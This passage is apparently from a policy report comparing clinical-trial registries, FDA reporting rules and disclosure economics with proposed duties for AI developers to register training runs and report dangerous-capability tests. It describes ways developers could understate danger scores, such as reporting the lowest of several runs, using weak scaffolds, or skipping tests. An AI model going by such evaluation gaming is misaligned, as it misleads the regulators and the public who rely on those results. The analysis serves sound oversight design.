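Sponsors complied most when they stood to lose something. They could not publish in a leading journal without a registry entry, and the trials with a perfect record in Zou's study all supported applications to sell a drug. AI developers don't need to publish in journals, and in most cases they don't need a regulator's approval. A registry for them would need fines that officials actually impose or some benefit that depends on registering.

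### Five runs and one reported score

Suppose a model succeeds at dangerous tasks 30 per cent of the time. On a test of 20 tasks it should solve six, but chance typically moves the score by about two tasks in either direction. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, that score will average about 18 per cent. The result is real, but a reader has no way to tell that it is too low.

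The effect is larger if precautions depend on a threshold. The table is for a developer that must act when a score reaches 25 per cent, or five tasks out of 20.

| What the developer reports | Average score | Chance of a score below 25% |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | 30% | 24% |
| The lowest of five runs | 18% | 74% |
| The mean of five runs | 30% | 11% |

If the developer had registered beforehand that it would run the test five times and report the mean, an official who received one score would ask for the other four. Even if the developer could produce only the lowest score, an official who knew the number of runs could roughly correct for it, because a lowest score of 18 per cent in five runs suggests a true rate near 30 per cent. A similar entry for Meta would have shown how many of its 27 private variants it had tested to get its leaderboard result.

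These figures assume that luck affects each attempt separately. If the model always solves the same six tasks, all five runs give the same score and the developer gains nothing by choosing among them. The developer could still choose among different tests, scaffolds or token limits, much as drug researchers choose among outcomes, so the registry entry has to specify those as well.

### An entry for a training run

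The fields of a trial registry translate fairly directly. The example below uses the hacking test from the earlier section on scaling experiments.

| Trial registry | Training-run registry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design and size of the study | Planned compute, weights and training tokens | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Primary outcome | Tests, number of runs, scaffold and token limit | 100 hacking exercises, five runs, mean score |
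| No equivalent | Forecast, with a range | 39%, range 26 to 54% |
| No equivalent | Threshold for concern, and what the developer will do if the model reaches it | 50%, stronger protection of the weights |
| Primary completion date | Date of result | 14 days after training ends |

Drug sponsors don't have to register a prediction. In an AI registry, a prediction may be the most valuable field, because it would build the track record officials need. Marin has already filed such a forecast for Delphi.

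Medicine's one-year deadline for reporting trial results would be far too long for AI, because AISI found that models' hacking ability is growing quickly. To get an early warning, officials would also need scores from checkpoints partway through training, while the developer could still change its plans.

Part of the entry can stay confidential. ClinicalTrials.gov withholds whether a trial is part of certain FDA applications, because that information is commercially confidential. An AI developer could give the full entry to a regulator and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the text. The code would reveal nothing about the plan, but if the regulator later released the entry, anyone could use the code to confirm that nobody had altered it.

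### Changing plans and small experiments

Engineers may adjust a training run every day, replacing some of the data or restarting after a fault. Trial plans also change, so ClinicalTrials.gov keeps dated earlier versions of each entry, and COMPare used these. An AI registry could work the same way if it required amendments only for changes that affect the forecast or the tests, such as a 20 per cent increase in compute. The original forecast would have to stay on file beside any new one. Otherwise a developer could check early checkpoint scores and keep revising its prediction until it was right.

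The number of experiments is a harder problem. If a company ran 5,000 small experiments a year and each took an official four hours to check, about the middle of COMPare's range, checking them would take roughly a dozen full-time staff for that company alone. Checking twenty large runs would take one person two weeks, but a registry limited to large runs would miss the earliest warnings. As a compromise, developers could register any experiment, however small, that includes a test for a dangerous capability or supplies data for a registered forecast. They would keep an automatic log of the rest, which inspectors could sample.

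A developer can also run a test privately and see the result before registering it. This is difficult with a drug trial, which takes years and involves patients, hospitals and an ethics board, though some teams do register late. The 2019 study found that 92 of 559 trials were registered only after they finished. A hacking test on a small model, by contrast, may take an afternoon on the company's own machines. To prevent this, an outside body could withhold the test questions until the developer had filed its entry, or inspectors could compare the entry with the computers' logs.

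Registration could also do harm if officials treated unplanned findings exactly as drug researchers do. Drug researchers consider an unregistered benefit weak evidence because, among many outcomes, it may have appeared by chance. With dangerous capabilities, the developer usually has more reason to hope for a low score, and ignoring a real danger may do much more harm than investigating a false alarm. A developer that finds by accident that a model can break into computer networks should have to report it, whether or not the test was in its plan.

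In 2023 the legal scholars Gillian Hadfield and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models. Belfield's list of what to file before a major training run, which includes the expected capability, is closer to a trial registry. A US executive order of October 2023 took a similar approach, directing the government to make companies report planned training of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify officials of models above a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP.

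Compute is a convenient trigger for registration because a developer knows it in advance, but it can miss the models that matter. By McCandlish's figures, a registry with the American compute threshold would have left out most of the Claude models released in 2026.

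## The FDA's access to company data: what it caught and what it missed

The FDA sees much more than a public registry contains, because a company needs its permission to test a new drug on people and again to sell it. The agency has used this access to catch misleading results and keep dangerous drugs off the market. But companies have sometimes hidden data from the agency, and it has sometimes been slow to act on warnings in its own files.

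### What a sponsor files, and when

Before anyone takes a new drug, the sponsor must submit an investigational new drug application. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require it to include a description of the drug and its manufacture, a plan for the coming year and a protocol for each trial. The protocol for a first trial can be brief, as long as it covers the number of patients, the doses and the essential safety monitoring, but later trials need detailed protocols.

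The sponsor must also submit the laboratory and animal studies that convinced it the drug was reasonably safe to try. It can summarize some of this work, but it must supply a full table of the data for each toxicology study that mainly supports the safety of the trial. It must also say who evaluated the results and where inspectors can see the records.

The sponsor then waits 30 days, after which the trial may begin unless the FDA objects. The agency therefore does not have to declare the drug safe at this stage. If it objects, it imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends a trial. One ground for a hold is that the application contains too little information to assess the risks, so a sponsor that files an incomplete account can lose time even if its drug is harmless.

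To sell the drug, the company files a second application with results for individual patients, including detailed records of those who died or dropped out because of an adverse event. FDA staff reanalyse these data, as they did for the antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues studied. The review takes 6 to 10 months, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models based mainly on aircraft certification.

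| When | What the FDA receives | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the first trial | Laboratory and animal data, trial protocol | Danger tests on small models, plan for the large run |
| Within 7 days | Unexpected deaths or life-threatening reactions that the drug may have caused | A model breaks into a real computer system |
| Within 15 days | Other serious unexpected reactions, and findings from any study that suggest a significant risk | An alarming score from a small model or a checkpoint |
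| Every year | Progress of each trial, list of laboratory and animal studies | List of experiments and their main results |
| Before sale | Results for individual patients | Full records of the finished model's tests |

### The duty to report laboratory findings

The 15-day rule is the closest thing in existing law to a duty to report scaling evidence. The eCFR's *IND safety reporting* page sets out the rule, section 312.32 of the drug regulations. A sponsor must report any finding from animal or laboratory testing that suggests a significant risk to people exposed to the drug. Examples include signs that the drug causes cancer or birth defects, or that it damages organs at doses close to what people will receive. The duty applies to testing "whether or not conducted by the sponsor", so a sponsor must also report such findings from a university or a rival. Reports must go to both the FDA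 and the researchers running the sponsor's trials.

For AI, an equivalent rule would cover any result from a small model or an early checkpoint that suggests a significant risk from a model the developer is training or plans to train. The drug rule also offers a practical test of which results count, since a reportable finding would ordinarily lead the sponsor to change the trial's protocol, consent form or another safety arrangement. In the earlier hacking example, the developer forecast a success rate of 39 per cent, with a range that reached 54 per cent. That forecast would be reportable if a careful developer would respond by protecting the model's weights better. A loss curve that only helped the developer choose between two model sizes would not be reportable. Such a rule would let the company keep much of its most commercially sensitive evidence private.

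The regulation explicitly allows a sponsor to file a report without admitting that the drug caused harm. AI developers would probably want the same protection, since a company might otherwise hesitate to report an ambiguous result that a court could later treat as an admission of fault.

The drug rule has two weaknesses that an AI law could avoid. The 15 days begin only when the sponsor decides that the information qualifies for reporting, so a slow internal investigation can postpone the report. For unexpected deaths and life-threatening reactions, the 7 days begin when the sponsor first receives the information, which is the safer starting point. The rule also covers only companies that have applied to test a drug on people, so a company that abandons a compound after alarming animal tests, before applying, does not have to report them to the FDA. An AI law that applied only to developers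 that had registered a large training run would similarly miss alarming small experiments by a company that never went ahead with the run.

A broad duty can also produce too many reports. In 2010 the FDA adopted the present wording, which defines a suspected reaction as one for which there is evidence of a causal link (Federal Register, 2010), but sponsors kept sending large numbers of reports. In 2016 Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the FDA audited 160 of the urgent reports sent to the agency's cancer office, which was receiving more than 17,000 a year, and judged only 22 of them (14 per cent) informative. A company that fears punishment for leaving something out has good reason to report everything, and an AI regulator with a small staff could easily miss the one result that mattered.

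### The disasters behind the FDA's powers

In 1937 the drug maker S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but not the toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA had only 60 days to reject a drug before the company could start selling it, and that the FDA could not demand evidence that the drug worked.

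Two drugs from one company, William S. Merrell, showed the limits of this system. Merrell's application to sell the first, a high cholesterol treatment called MER/29, contained false animal data. When a monkey on the drug fell ill, a manager told a laboratory technician, Beulah Jordan, to replace it in the records with a healthy animal that had never received the drug. The FDA's reviewers read the application and allowed the drug to be sold, and Merrell put it on the market in 1960. Another company, Merck, later told Merrell while the drug was still on sale that MER/29 had caused cataracts in Merck's laboratory animals.

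The fraud came out by chance, when Jordan's husband mentioned it to an FDA inspector he carpooled with. In April 1962, inspectors arrived at Merrell's laboratories without warning and compared the original records with the application. Merrell withdrew the drug that month. By then hundreds of thousands of people had taken it, and some had developed cataracts. Merrell and its parent company later pleaded no contest to criminal charges and paid $80,000 in fines. Three of their scientists received six months' probation.

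Merrell had also applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's medical officer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the 60-day clock. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because it was causing severe birth defects. It had harmed thousands of children abroad and, according to *Certified Safe*, 17 in the United States. Some of the American cases came from tablets that Merrell had given to more than a thousand doctors for what it called trials, which had not required the FDA's permission.

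The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 closed most of these gaps. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA had 180 days to decide, and a drug could no longer go on sale simply because the agency had run out of time. The amendments also gave the FDA authority over human trials, and the rules that followed required sponsors to submit their animal results before testing a drug on people.

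The two cases support giving regulators different powers. Kelsey had no evidence of birth defects when she first held thalidomide back, and the right to read Merrell's file would not have stopped the sale without the power to refuse approval. The agency also had that power over MER/29 but used it badly because the file was false, and only an informant and an inspection exposed the fraud.

### What the FDA saw in the Celebrex trial

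Access has worked best when a company gave the FDA complete data and published only part of it. In September 2000 the medical journal JAMA published a trial that compared celecoxib (Celebrex), a painkiller, with two older drugs in about 8,000 people with arthritis. The article reported only the first six months of results and suggested that celecoxib caused fewer serious ulcers. But some patients stayed in the trial for more than a year, and the FDA had the complete results. Peter Jüni and colleagues pointed out in the BMJ in 2002 that nearly all the ulcer complications in the second half of the trial occurred in patients on celecoxib. The FDA kept the standard ulcer warning on the drug's label.

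Doctors who relied on the article would have reached a different conclusion from the agency's reviewers, even though nothing in it was made up. An AI developer could do something similar by publishing hacking scores from only the first half of a training run, before the scores began to rise. A regulator with the scores from every checkpoint would see the rise.

The FDA also published its reviewers' analysis of the trial before a public meeting in early 2001. Jüni's team and other outsiders used this material to challenge the article, so the correction depended on the FDA publishing its analysis as well as having access to the company's data.

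### Data that companies withheld or changed

After the FDA approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) in 1999, GlaxoSmithKline still had to send the agency regular safety reports. Between 2001 and 2007 the company left out certain data, including information about two studies it had run because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. In July 2012 the company pleaded guilty to failing to report the data, as part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered other drugs and other offences. The criminal fine for the Avandia failures was $242.6 million, roughly one month's sales at the drug's peak.

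The omissions may not have hidden a real danger. The FDA restricted Avandia in 2010 but lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after independent experts re-examined a large trial and did not confirm the increase in heart attacks. The omissions still mattered because, for several years, the agency had to judge the drug without evidence it was legally entitled to see.

Zolgensma, a gene therapy for infants with a severe muscle-wasting disease, shows how the need for approval can also give a company a reason to delay reporting a problem. The FDA approved it on 24 May 2019. On 28 June its maker, the Novartis subsidiary AveXis, told the agency that someone had manipulated data from the mouse tests the company used to compare the strength of different batches. AveXis had known of the allegations since 14 March, ten weeks before the approval, and said it had wanted to investigate first.

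The FDA made the matter public in August 2019. It judged that the human evidence still supported the therapy and left it on sale. It warned of possible civil or criminal penalties but closed its inspection in 2020 without imposing any. Novartis promised to tell the agency about future credible allegations of this kind within five business days. That promise suggests a useful rule for AI. A developer with credible doubts about evidence it had already filed would have to report them before finishing its own investigation.

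### Warnings the FDA was slow to pass on

The FDA had the results of antidepressant trials in children, including the GlaxoSmithKline results behind Eliot Spitzer's lawsuit, before doctors had a full picture of them. In June 2003 Britain's regulator advised against giving paroxetine to anyone under 18, and by December it had extended the advice to most similar drugs. The FDA also issued a caution about paroxetine that June. One of its reviewers, Andrew Mosholder, then analysed the trials and concluded that the drugs nearly doubled the rate of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. His superiors did not let him present that conclusion at a public advisory meeting in February 2004.

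They had a scientific reason for caution, because companies had classified events inconsistently. One girl counted as suicidal had only slapped herself. The agency asked outside specialists to reclassify the events, and its new analysis broadly agreed with Mosholder's. Across 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients, the rate of suicidal thoughts or behaviour was about 4 per cent on the drugs and 2 per cent on placebo, with no suicides. The FDA ordered its strongest type of warning in October 2004, eight months after the meeting. Researchers still disagree about whether the warning did harm by discouraging treatment.

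The FDA also had a warning about Avandia before the public did. GlaxoSmithKline withheld some studies, but in August 2006 it gave the agency a combined analysis of 42 trials that suggested about a 30 per cent higher risk of heart problems caused by poor blood flow. The public learned of the possible risk nine months later, when outside researchers published their own analysis.

In both cases the FDA already had the evidence, so stronger disclosure duties on the company would not have shortened these delays. An AI law could set a deadline for the regulator to act on a warning or explain in writing why it has not. It could also protect staff who disagree with their superiors. Waiting for better evidence may sometimes be right, as the misclassified events show, but at the pace the AI Security Institute measured in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow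 almost fourfold during a nine-month delay.

### Secrecy and the rejection letters

The FDA can demand so much partly because it promises to keep most of it secret. It does not usually confirm that an investigational application exists unless the company already has, and an official who reveals a trade secret can face criminal charges. When the agency approves a new drug, it publishes much of its own review. When it has rejected a drug, outsiders have usually learned only what the company chose to tell them.

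There is direct evidence that companies select what they disclose when the regulator has an unfavourable finding. When the FDA cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the sponsor a complete response letter with its reasons. In Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, Josh Morrison describes a 2015 study in which FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 reasons, about 11 each, and the press releases reflected only 93 of them (14 per cent).

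An FDA task force proposed publishing the letters in 2010, but the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, who later ran the FDA, said the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact the letters, not objections from industry. The FDA began publishing them in July 2025 with a release of more than 200 letters. These concerned products that it had later approved, and most were already public (Wicks and Butler 2025, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*). A second release in September contained 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler 2025) described these as the first of their kind open to the public. The FDA promised to publish future letters promptly.

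Industry objected to the releases. FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update* reported that a law firm petitioned the agency in April 2026 on behalf of an unnamed drug company, mainly to request notice before publication so that sponsors could contest the redactions. The FDA stopped releasing letters that month but confirmed this only in July, days before it posted another 14, according to Fierce Biotech. A lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert* argued that releasing letters about unapproved drugs broke the agency's own regulations. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reported that the government then listed plans for a new rule to permit such releases.

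In October the FDA defended the policy in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), arguing that selective announcements could mislead patients and investors. By 12 November it appeared to have paused the releases again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026). Such frequent changes make it hard for companies to know what will stay secret. An AI law could reduce this uncertainty by specifying which parts of a filing the regulator may publish and giving developers a short period to dispute redactions.

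### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

The comparison with drug approval became a political issue in the United States in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove advanced AI systems safe before release, and compared it to FDA review. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) accepted that the models posed real cybersecurity risks but rejected pre-release approval as the remedy. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expected little gain in security and significant harm to competition. The order that President Trump signed in June disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*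 noted.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?* They define approval regulation as a system in which the government grants a licence based partly or wholly on required experiments, and they doubt that a simple version would suit advanced AI. A drug is a fixed chemical, whereas developers and users keep modifying a model, so it is hard to say what the regulator has approved. Nobody can yet list the possible harms of AI or reliably estimate their probabilities. The harms can spread beyond the people who use the product, and many companies share responsibility. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments should first learn from other forms of regulation and improve their tests.

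Their objections mainly concern whether officials could certify a model as safe. A regulator that only collected evidence would not have to certify anything, but it would lack the FDA's best means of obtaining complete data, the power to refuse approval. The Avandia case supports this concern, because GlaxoSmithKline left out the data after the drug was approved, when omissions no longer put its launch at risk.

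An AI regulator with the power to block releases would also have less influence than the FDA. A drug company earns nothing from a drug it cannot sell, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use among the main problems for approval regulation, and proposes requiring developers to get authorisation before a large training run. Their applications would have to include estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress, which is scaling evidence.

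A rule modelled on the clinical hold would require less of officials. The developer would file its evidence 30 days before a large run and could begin unless the regulator objected that the filing was incomplete. Officials could insist on proper evidence without certifying that the model was safe, but they could also abuse this power by repeatedly asking for more. The drug regulations limit this risk by requiring the FDA to explain a hold in writing within 30 days, to answer a sponsor's complete response within 30 days, and to hear appeals.

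In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) worries mainly about political abuse. He argues that an FDA for AI would invite regulatory capture, in which companies gain undue influence over their regulator, and would let a government punish companies it disliked. He still considers the FDA's established process better than what the White House did. In June 2026 the government used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market. According to Londoño, it justified this with verbal evidence, and no expert evaluation was reported. The government thus had a crude power to stop a release but no settled rules about what evidence developers had to file, whereas the FDA has both the power and the rules.

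The FDA itself is short of staff, with more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 after a mass departure the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). An AI regulator would need fewer people, because only a few companies train the most advanced models. METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff, so a similar review of five companies every quarter would take about a dozen. They would be hard to recruit, though, because AI companies compete for the same specialists and can pay far more than a government.

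An AI regulator would also need to inspect original records without an invitation, which METR cannot do. The MER/29 case showed that even a careful reader can't detect a well-made false table from the table alone. Inspectors would also depend on people like Beulah Jordan and her husband, so *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers in the industry.

The FDA's penalties for dishonesty have ranged from nothing to a fine of a few hundred million dollars. The agency can also propose to end a drug's trials if an application contains an untrue statement or omits required information, which may deter a sponsor more than a fine. AI developers already face some of the same legal risk, because knowingly making a false statement to any US federal agency about a matter it oversees can be a crime. Leaving something out is usually an offence only if the law requires the company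 to report it. Prosecutors could charge GlaxoSmithKline over the missing Avandia data because the company had a legal duty to file them.

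## Economic theory: when a duty to disclose discourages testing

Some economists argue that companies will reveal what they know even without a duty to disclose, because people assume the worst of a company that stays silent. This works only if outsiders know which companies have evidence, and for dangerous capabilities they usually don't. Other economists worry that a company that must report bad news will stop looking for it. This objection is more serious, but a legislature can largely address it by requiring tests as well as disclosure.

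### Why silence can count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later, but it can be vague or say nothing. If it says "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If it says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even if it has no competitors and will never meet these buyers again.

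Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result in *Good News and Bad News*, where buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable. In the process economists call unravelling, the sellers with the best products disclose first. Buyers then think less of those still silent, so the next best disclose too, until only the worst, who have nothing to gain from disclosing, stay silent.

If this worked for AI, a developer whose model scored 10 out of 100 on a hacking test would publish the score to avoid being mistaken for one that scored 50. The developer that scored 20 would then publish too, and no law would be necessary. But Grossman's buyers care about apples because they will eat them. A company that buys an AI model to write software has little reason to pay less because the model might help a stranger make a weapon. The pressure to disclose would have to come from investors, the public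 or a regulator, and a regulator that cannot hold back a model has few ways to penalize a developer for withholding its results.

People often fail to infer that withheld information is bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. A regulator that assesses a few major models a year would get little feedback of that kind.

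### When nobody knows who has tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the company earns. The paper's best-known explanation, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises it, is that a manager with bad news can pretend to have no news, and a manager who really has none cannot prove it.

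Suppose danger scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more danger, and half of all developers have run the test. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding a high score or hasn't tested. A developer that knows its score will publish it only if it is lower than the score outsiders assume for silent developers. In equilibrium, that assumed score is about 59. Developers with higher scores, 41 per cent of those that tested, stay silent. Outsiders treat them as if they had scored 59, although their average is about 79.

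| Share of developers that have tested | Score above which they stay silent | Share of tested developers that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59 | 41% |
| 90% | 76 | 24% |
| 99% | 91 | 9% |

A small amount of doubt is therefore enough to protect the most dangerous models. A developer can also hide part of a series of test results. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* gives the example of an investment fund that hides bad months by pretending its trading record is shorter. Similarly, a developer that has tested six small models could file only the results for the four whose scores look flat.

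Some of AI developers' evidence fits Grossman's assumptions, and the rest fits Dye's. Everyone knows that the leading companies have loss curves, because they would not pay for a large run without them. Silence about those curves still reveals little, since a company has obvious commercial reasons to keep them private. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes that unravelling also stops short when disclosure is costly. Danger tests on small models fit Dye's account much better, because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run.

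Dahm, González and Porteiro (2008), in *Trials, tricks and transparency*, modelled drug companies that can choose which trial results to report. In their model, a compulsory registry of trials can bring all the results into the open even if reporting them is voluntary, because outsiders know that a trial took place and a missing result looks bad. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for outside reviews of AI companies. The developer could block publication of the findings, but the public would still learn the review's purpose and dates. METR's pilot with four companies lacked this safeguard, since a company could leave without anyone outside knowing.

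### How a duty can make ignorance attractive

If the law requires every company that has tested to disclose its results, and companies obey, outsiders can conclude that a silent company hasn't tested. They no longer have a reason to suspect it of hiding anything.

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite worked out this effect in 1985 for a seller that can test its product free of charge. Without a duty to disclose, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and found something bad, so the seller tests and reports the result. With a duty, the seller can skip the test and honestly say it doesn't know. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* makes the same point about legal liability, which a seller can avoid either by disclosing what it learns or by not learning anything.

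Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modeled companies with different testing costs and consumers who draw sensible conclusions from silence. Testing was always worth more to a company when disclosure was voluntary, so more companies tested. A company that found a serious risk could keep quiet about it, and a company that had not tested sold less because consumers suspected it of hiding something. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society overall, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which.

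Their argument for voluntary disclosure is weaker for dangerous capabilities than for ordinary products. In their model, voluntary disclosure helps because the additional tests produce more favorable results, which companies publish and which lead consumers to buy products they would otherwise have avoided. An AI regulator mainly needs the unfavorable results, which the developer withholds under a voluntary rule. The additional tests would then improve public safety only if the developer acted on the results privately.

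Shavell had earlier favoured a duty for sellers to disclose. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), he found that a right to silence makes sellers spend too much on information, because some of their reward for learning comes from selling bad goods to unsuspecting buyers, which benefits nobody else. But Oren Bar-Gill and Ariel Porat showed in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that a duty is no longer ideal when sellers already know more than buyers before investigating. AI developers are in that position, because their ordinary research gives them a good idea of which danger tests would turn out badly.

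Research on scientific experiments gives mixed results too. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, considered a researcher who can run many experiments without the audience seeing how many. To convince a suspicious audience that nothing is missing, the researcher runs more experiments than if the number were visible, and discloses them all. The extra research can benefit society, so a disclosure duty that made it unnecessary could do harm. Henry also identified cases in which the researcher withholds evidence and a duty is more attractive. Dahm and colleagues found that full transparency deters some trials, because it reduces what companies gain from them. They therefore preferred, in principle, a voluntary results database without a compulsory registry, but gave qualified support to a compulsory registry when doctors cannot correctly predict which trials companies will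 run.

### A worked example

Suppose a planned model has a 20 per cent chance of having a certain hazard, and testing for it costs the developer $5 million. If the developer finds the hazard, fixing it privately costs $10 million. If the developer never finds it, the hazard eventually costs $50 million in emergency repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. If the developer has to disclose the hazard, the delay and repairs together cost $60 million.

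Without a duty to disclose, testing costs the developer an average of 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 and not testing costs 0.2 × 50 = 10, so it tests. With the duty, testing costs 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17 and not testing still costs 10, so the developer stops testing and the regulator receives nothing.

Subsidising the test would not solve the problem. Even a free test would cost the developer 12 on average under the duty, because nearly all the expense comes from the delay. The developer would go back to testing if disclosure cost it less than 25, which is a reason for regulators to keep filings confidential and respond to them quickly. It would also do so if an undiscovered hazard cost it more than 85, which stricter liability might ensure.

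An expected penalty above 7 for not testing has the same effect. If inspectors detect one skipped test in ten, the fine must exceed 70. The developer may also test and quietly fix a hazard without reporting it, which breaks the law. If the law imposes only a duty to disclose, this is the developer's cheapest option as long as the expected penalty for hiding a hazard is below 15. If the government raises that penalty above 15, the developer stops testing rather than starting to report. Once a separate penalty makes it test, the expected penalty for hiding a hazard must exceed 50 to make disclosure cheaper than a quiet fix.

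The example so far includes only the developer's costs and assumes that a private fix works completely. Suppose an undiscovered hazard also costs the public 300, disclosure prevents all of that harm, and a private fix removes the same share of the public's loss as of the developer's. The table shows the combined expected cost to the developer and the public.

| Share of the loss removed by a private fix | No duty | Duty to disclose only | Duties to test and disclose |
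|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 70 | 17 |
| 80% | 21 | 70 | 17 |
| Half | 70 | 70 | 17 |

If the fix removes the whole loss, the best law requires neither testing nor disclosure. If it removes 80 per cent, the developer still tests voluntarily, at an average cost to itself of 9, but the public is left with an expected loss of 12. Requiring both testing and disclosure is then slightly better than requiring neither. If the fix removes less than 70 per cent, the developer won't test voluntarily even without a duty to disclose, so that duty can't discourage testing. In every row, requiring disclosure but not testing is the worst choice or ties for it.

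A developer that fixes a dangerous capability privately probably solves only part of the problem. It can train a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, but users may find ways around the refusals, and a thief who copies the weights can remove them. If one company's small models show a new hacking ability, its competitors' models may soon have it too, and fixing one model does not prepare the people who defend computer networks.

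### Have companies chosen not to know?

Merck's painkiller Vioxx is one of the best-documented cases in medicine. In early 2000, a trial found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older drug. That May, Merck executives considered a trial to measure the risk to the heart but did not go ahead. The New York Times reported in 2004 that, according to a slide prepared for the meeting, the implied message of such a study was "not favorable". Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial with another purpose found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The slide suggests that Merck worried about how running the test would look, but it doesn't show that a duty to report the results was the reason Merck didn't run it.

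The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put American chemical companies under a rule closer to the one in the worked example. It required them to report any evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but did not generally require them to test a new chemical before making it. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office cited an Environmental Protection Agency estimate that only about 15 per cent of companies' notices of new chemicals included health or safety test data. The low share fits the theory, but testing also costs money, and companies might have tested just as little without the reporting duty.

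Some companies had run tests without reporting the results. When the agency offered to limit fines in the early 1990s, companies handed over more than 10,000 studies they had not previously submitted. Weak enforcement had let them do this, as in the worked example when the expected penalty is below 15.

Patent law provides clearer evidence, from an industry closer to AI, that a legal rule can lead companies to stay ignorant on purpose. An American court can triple the damages against a company that knowingly infringes a patent. In 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that some companies avoided reading their competitors' patents for this reason.

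### What AI developers could stop doing

AI developers need most scaling evidence to plan large training runs, so a duty to file it would probably not reduce the number of experiments much. Danger tests on small models are easier to drop, because a developer can plan a training run without them. A developer could also keep the tests but make them less revealing by using a weak scaffold or waiting until the large model is finished.

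The worked example may exaggerate how readily developers would drop danger tests. Leading developers already run these tests, partly because their own safety policies require it. They also need the results to choose safeguards, and some are happy to publicise an alarming score. Nobody has measured how developers would respond to a reporting duty.

Recent economic models of AI regulation mostly leave out this response. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled a laboratory that has already found a hazard and must decide whether to warn others, knowing that competitors may react. In one numerical illustration, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with such evidence report it when they can only do so publicly, and 31 per cent do when they can also report confidentially. These percentages depend on numbers that Ding chose, so they don't predict how real companies would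 behave. Ding doesn't model the decision to test, but recommends that an oversight body hold confidential, mandatory logs of evaluations, and cautions that mandatory rules may change which evaluations companies run.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds a similar danger in partial rules, though it studies minimum safety standards rather than reporting. In its model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard can leave the final product less safe than it would be with no standard, because the companies adjust their efforts in response.

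### Requiring the test as well as the result

Polinsky and Shavell accepted that a duty to disclose would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much companies test. They doubted that regulators know enough to do this, and gave examples of narrow testing rules. American bicycle makers had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers had to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but not check whether the smoke was poisonous.

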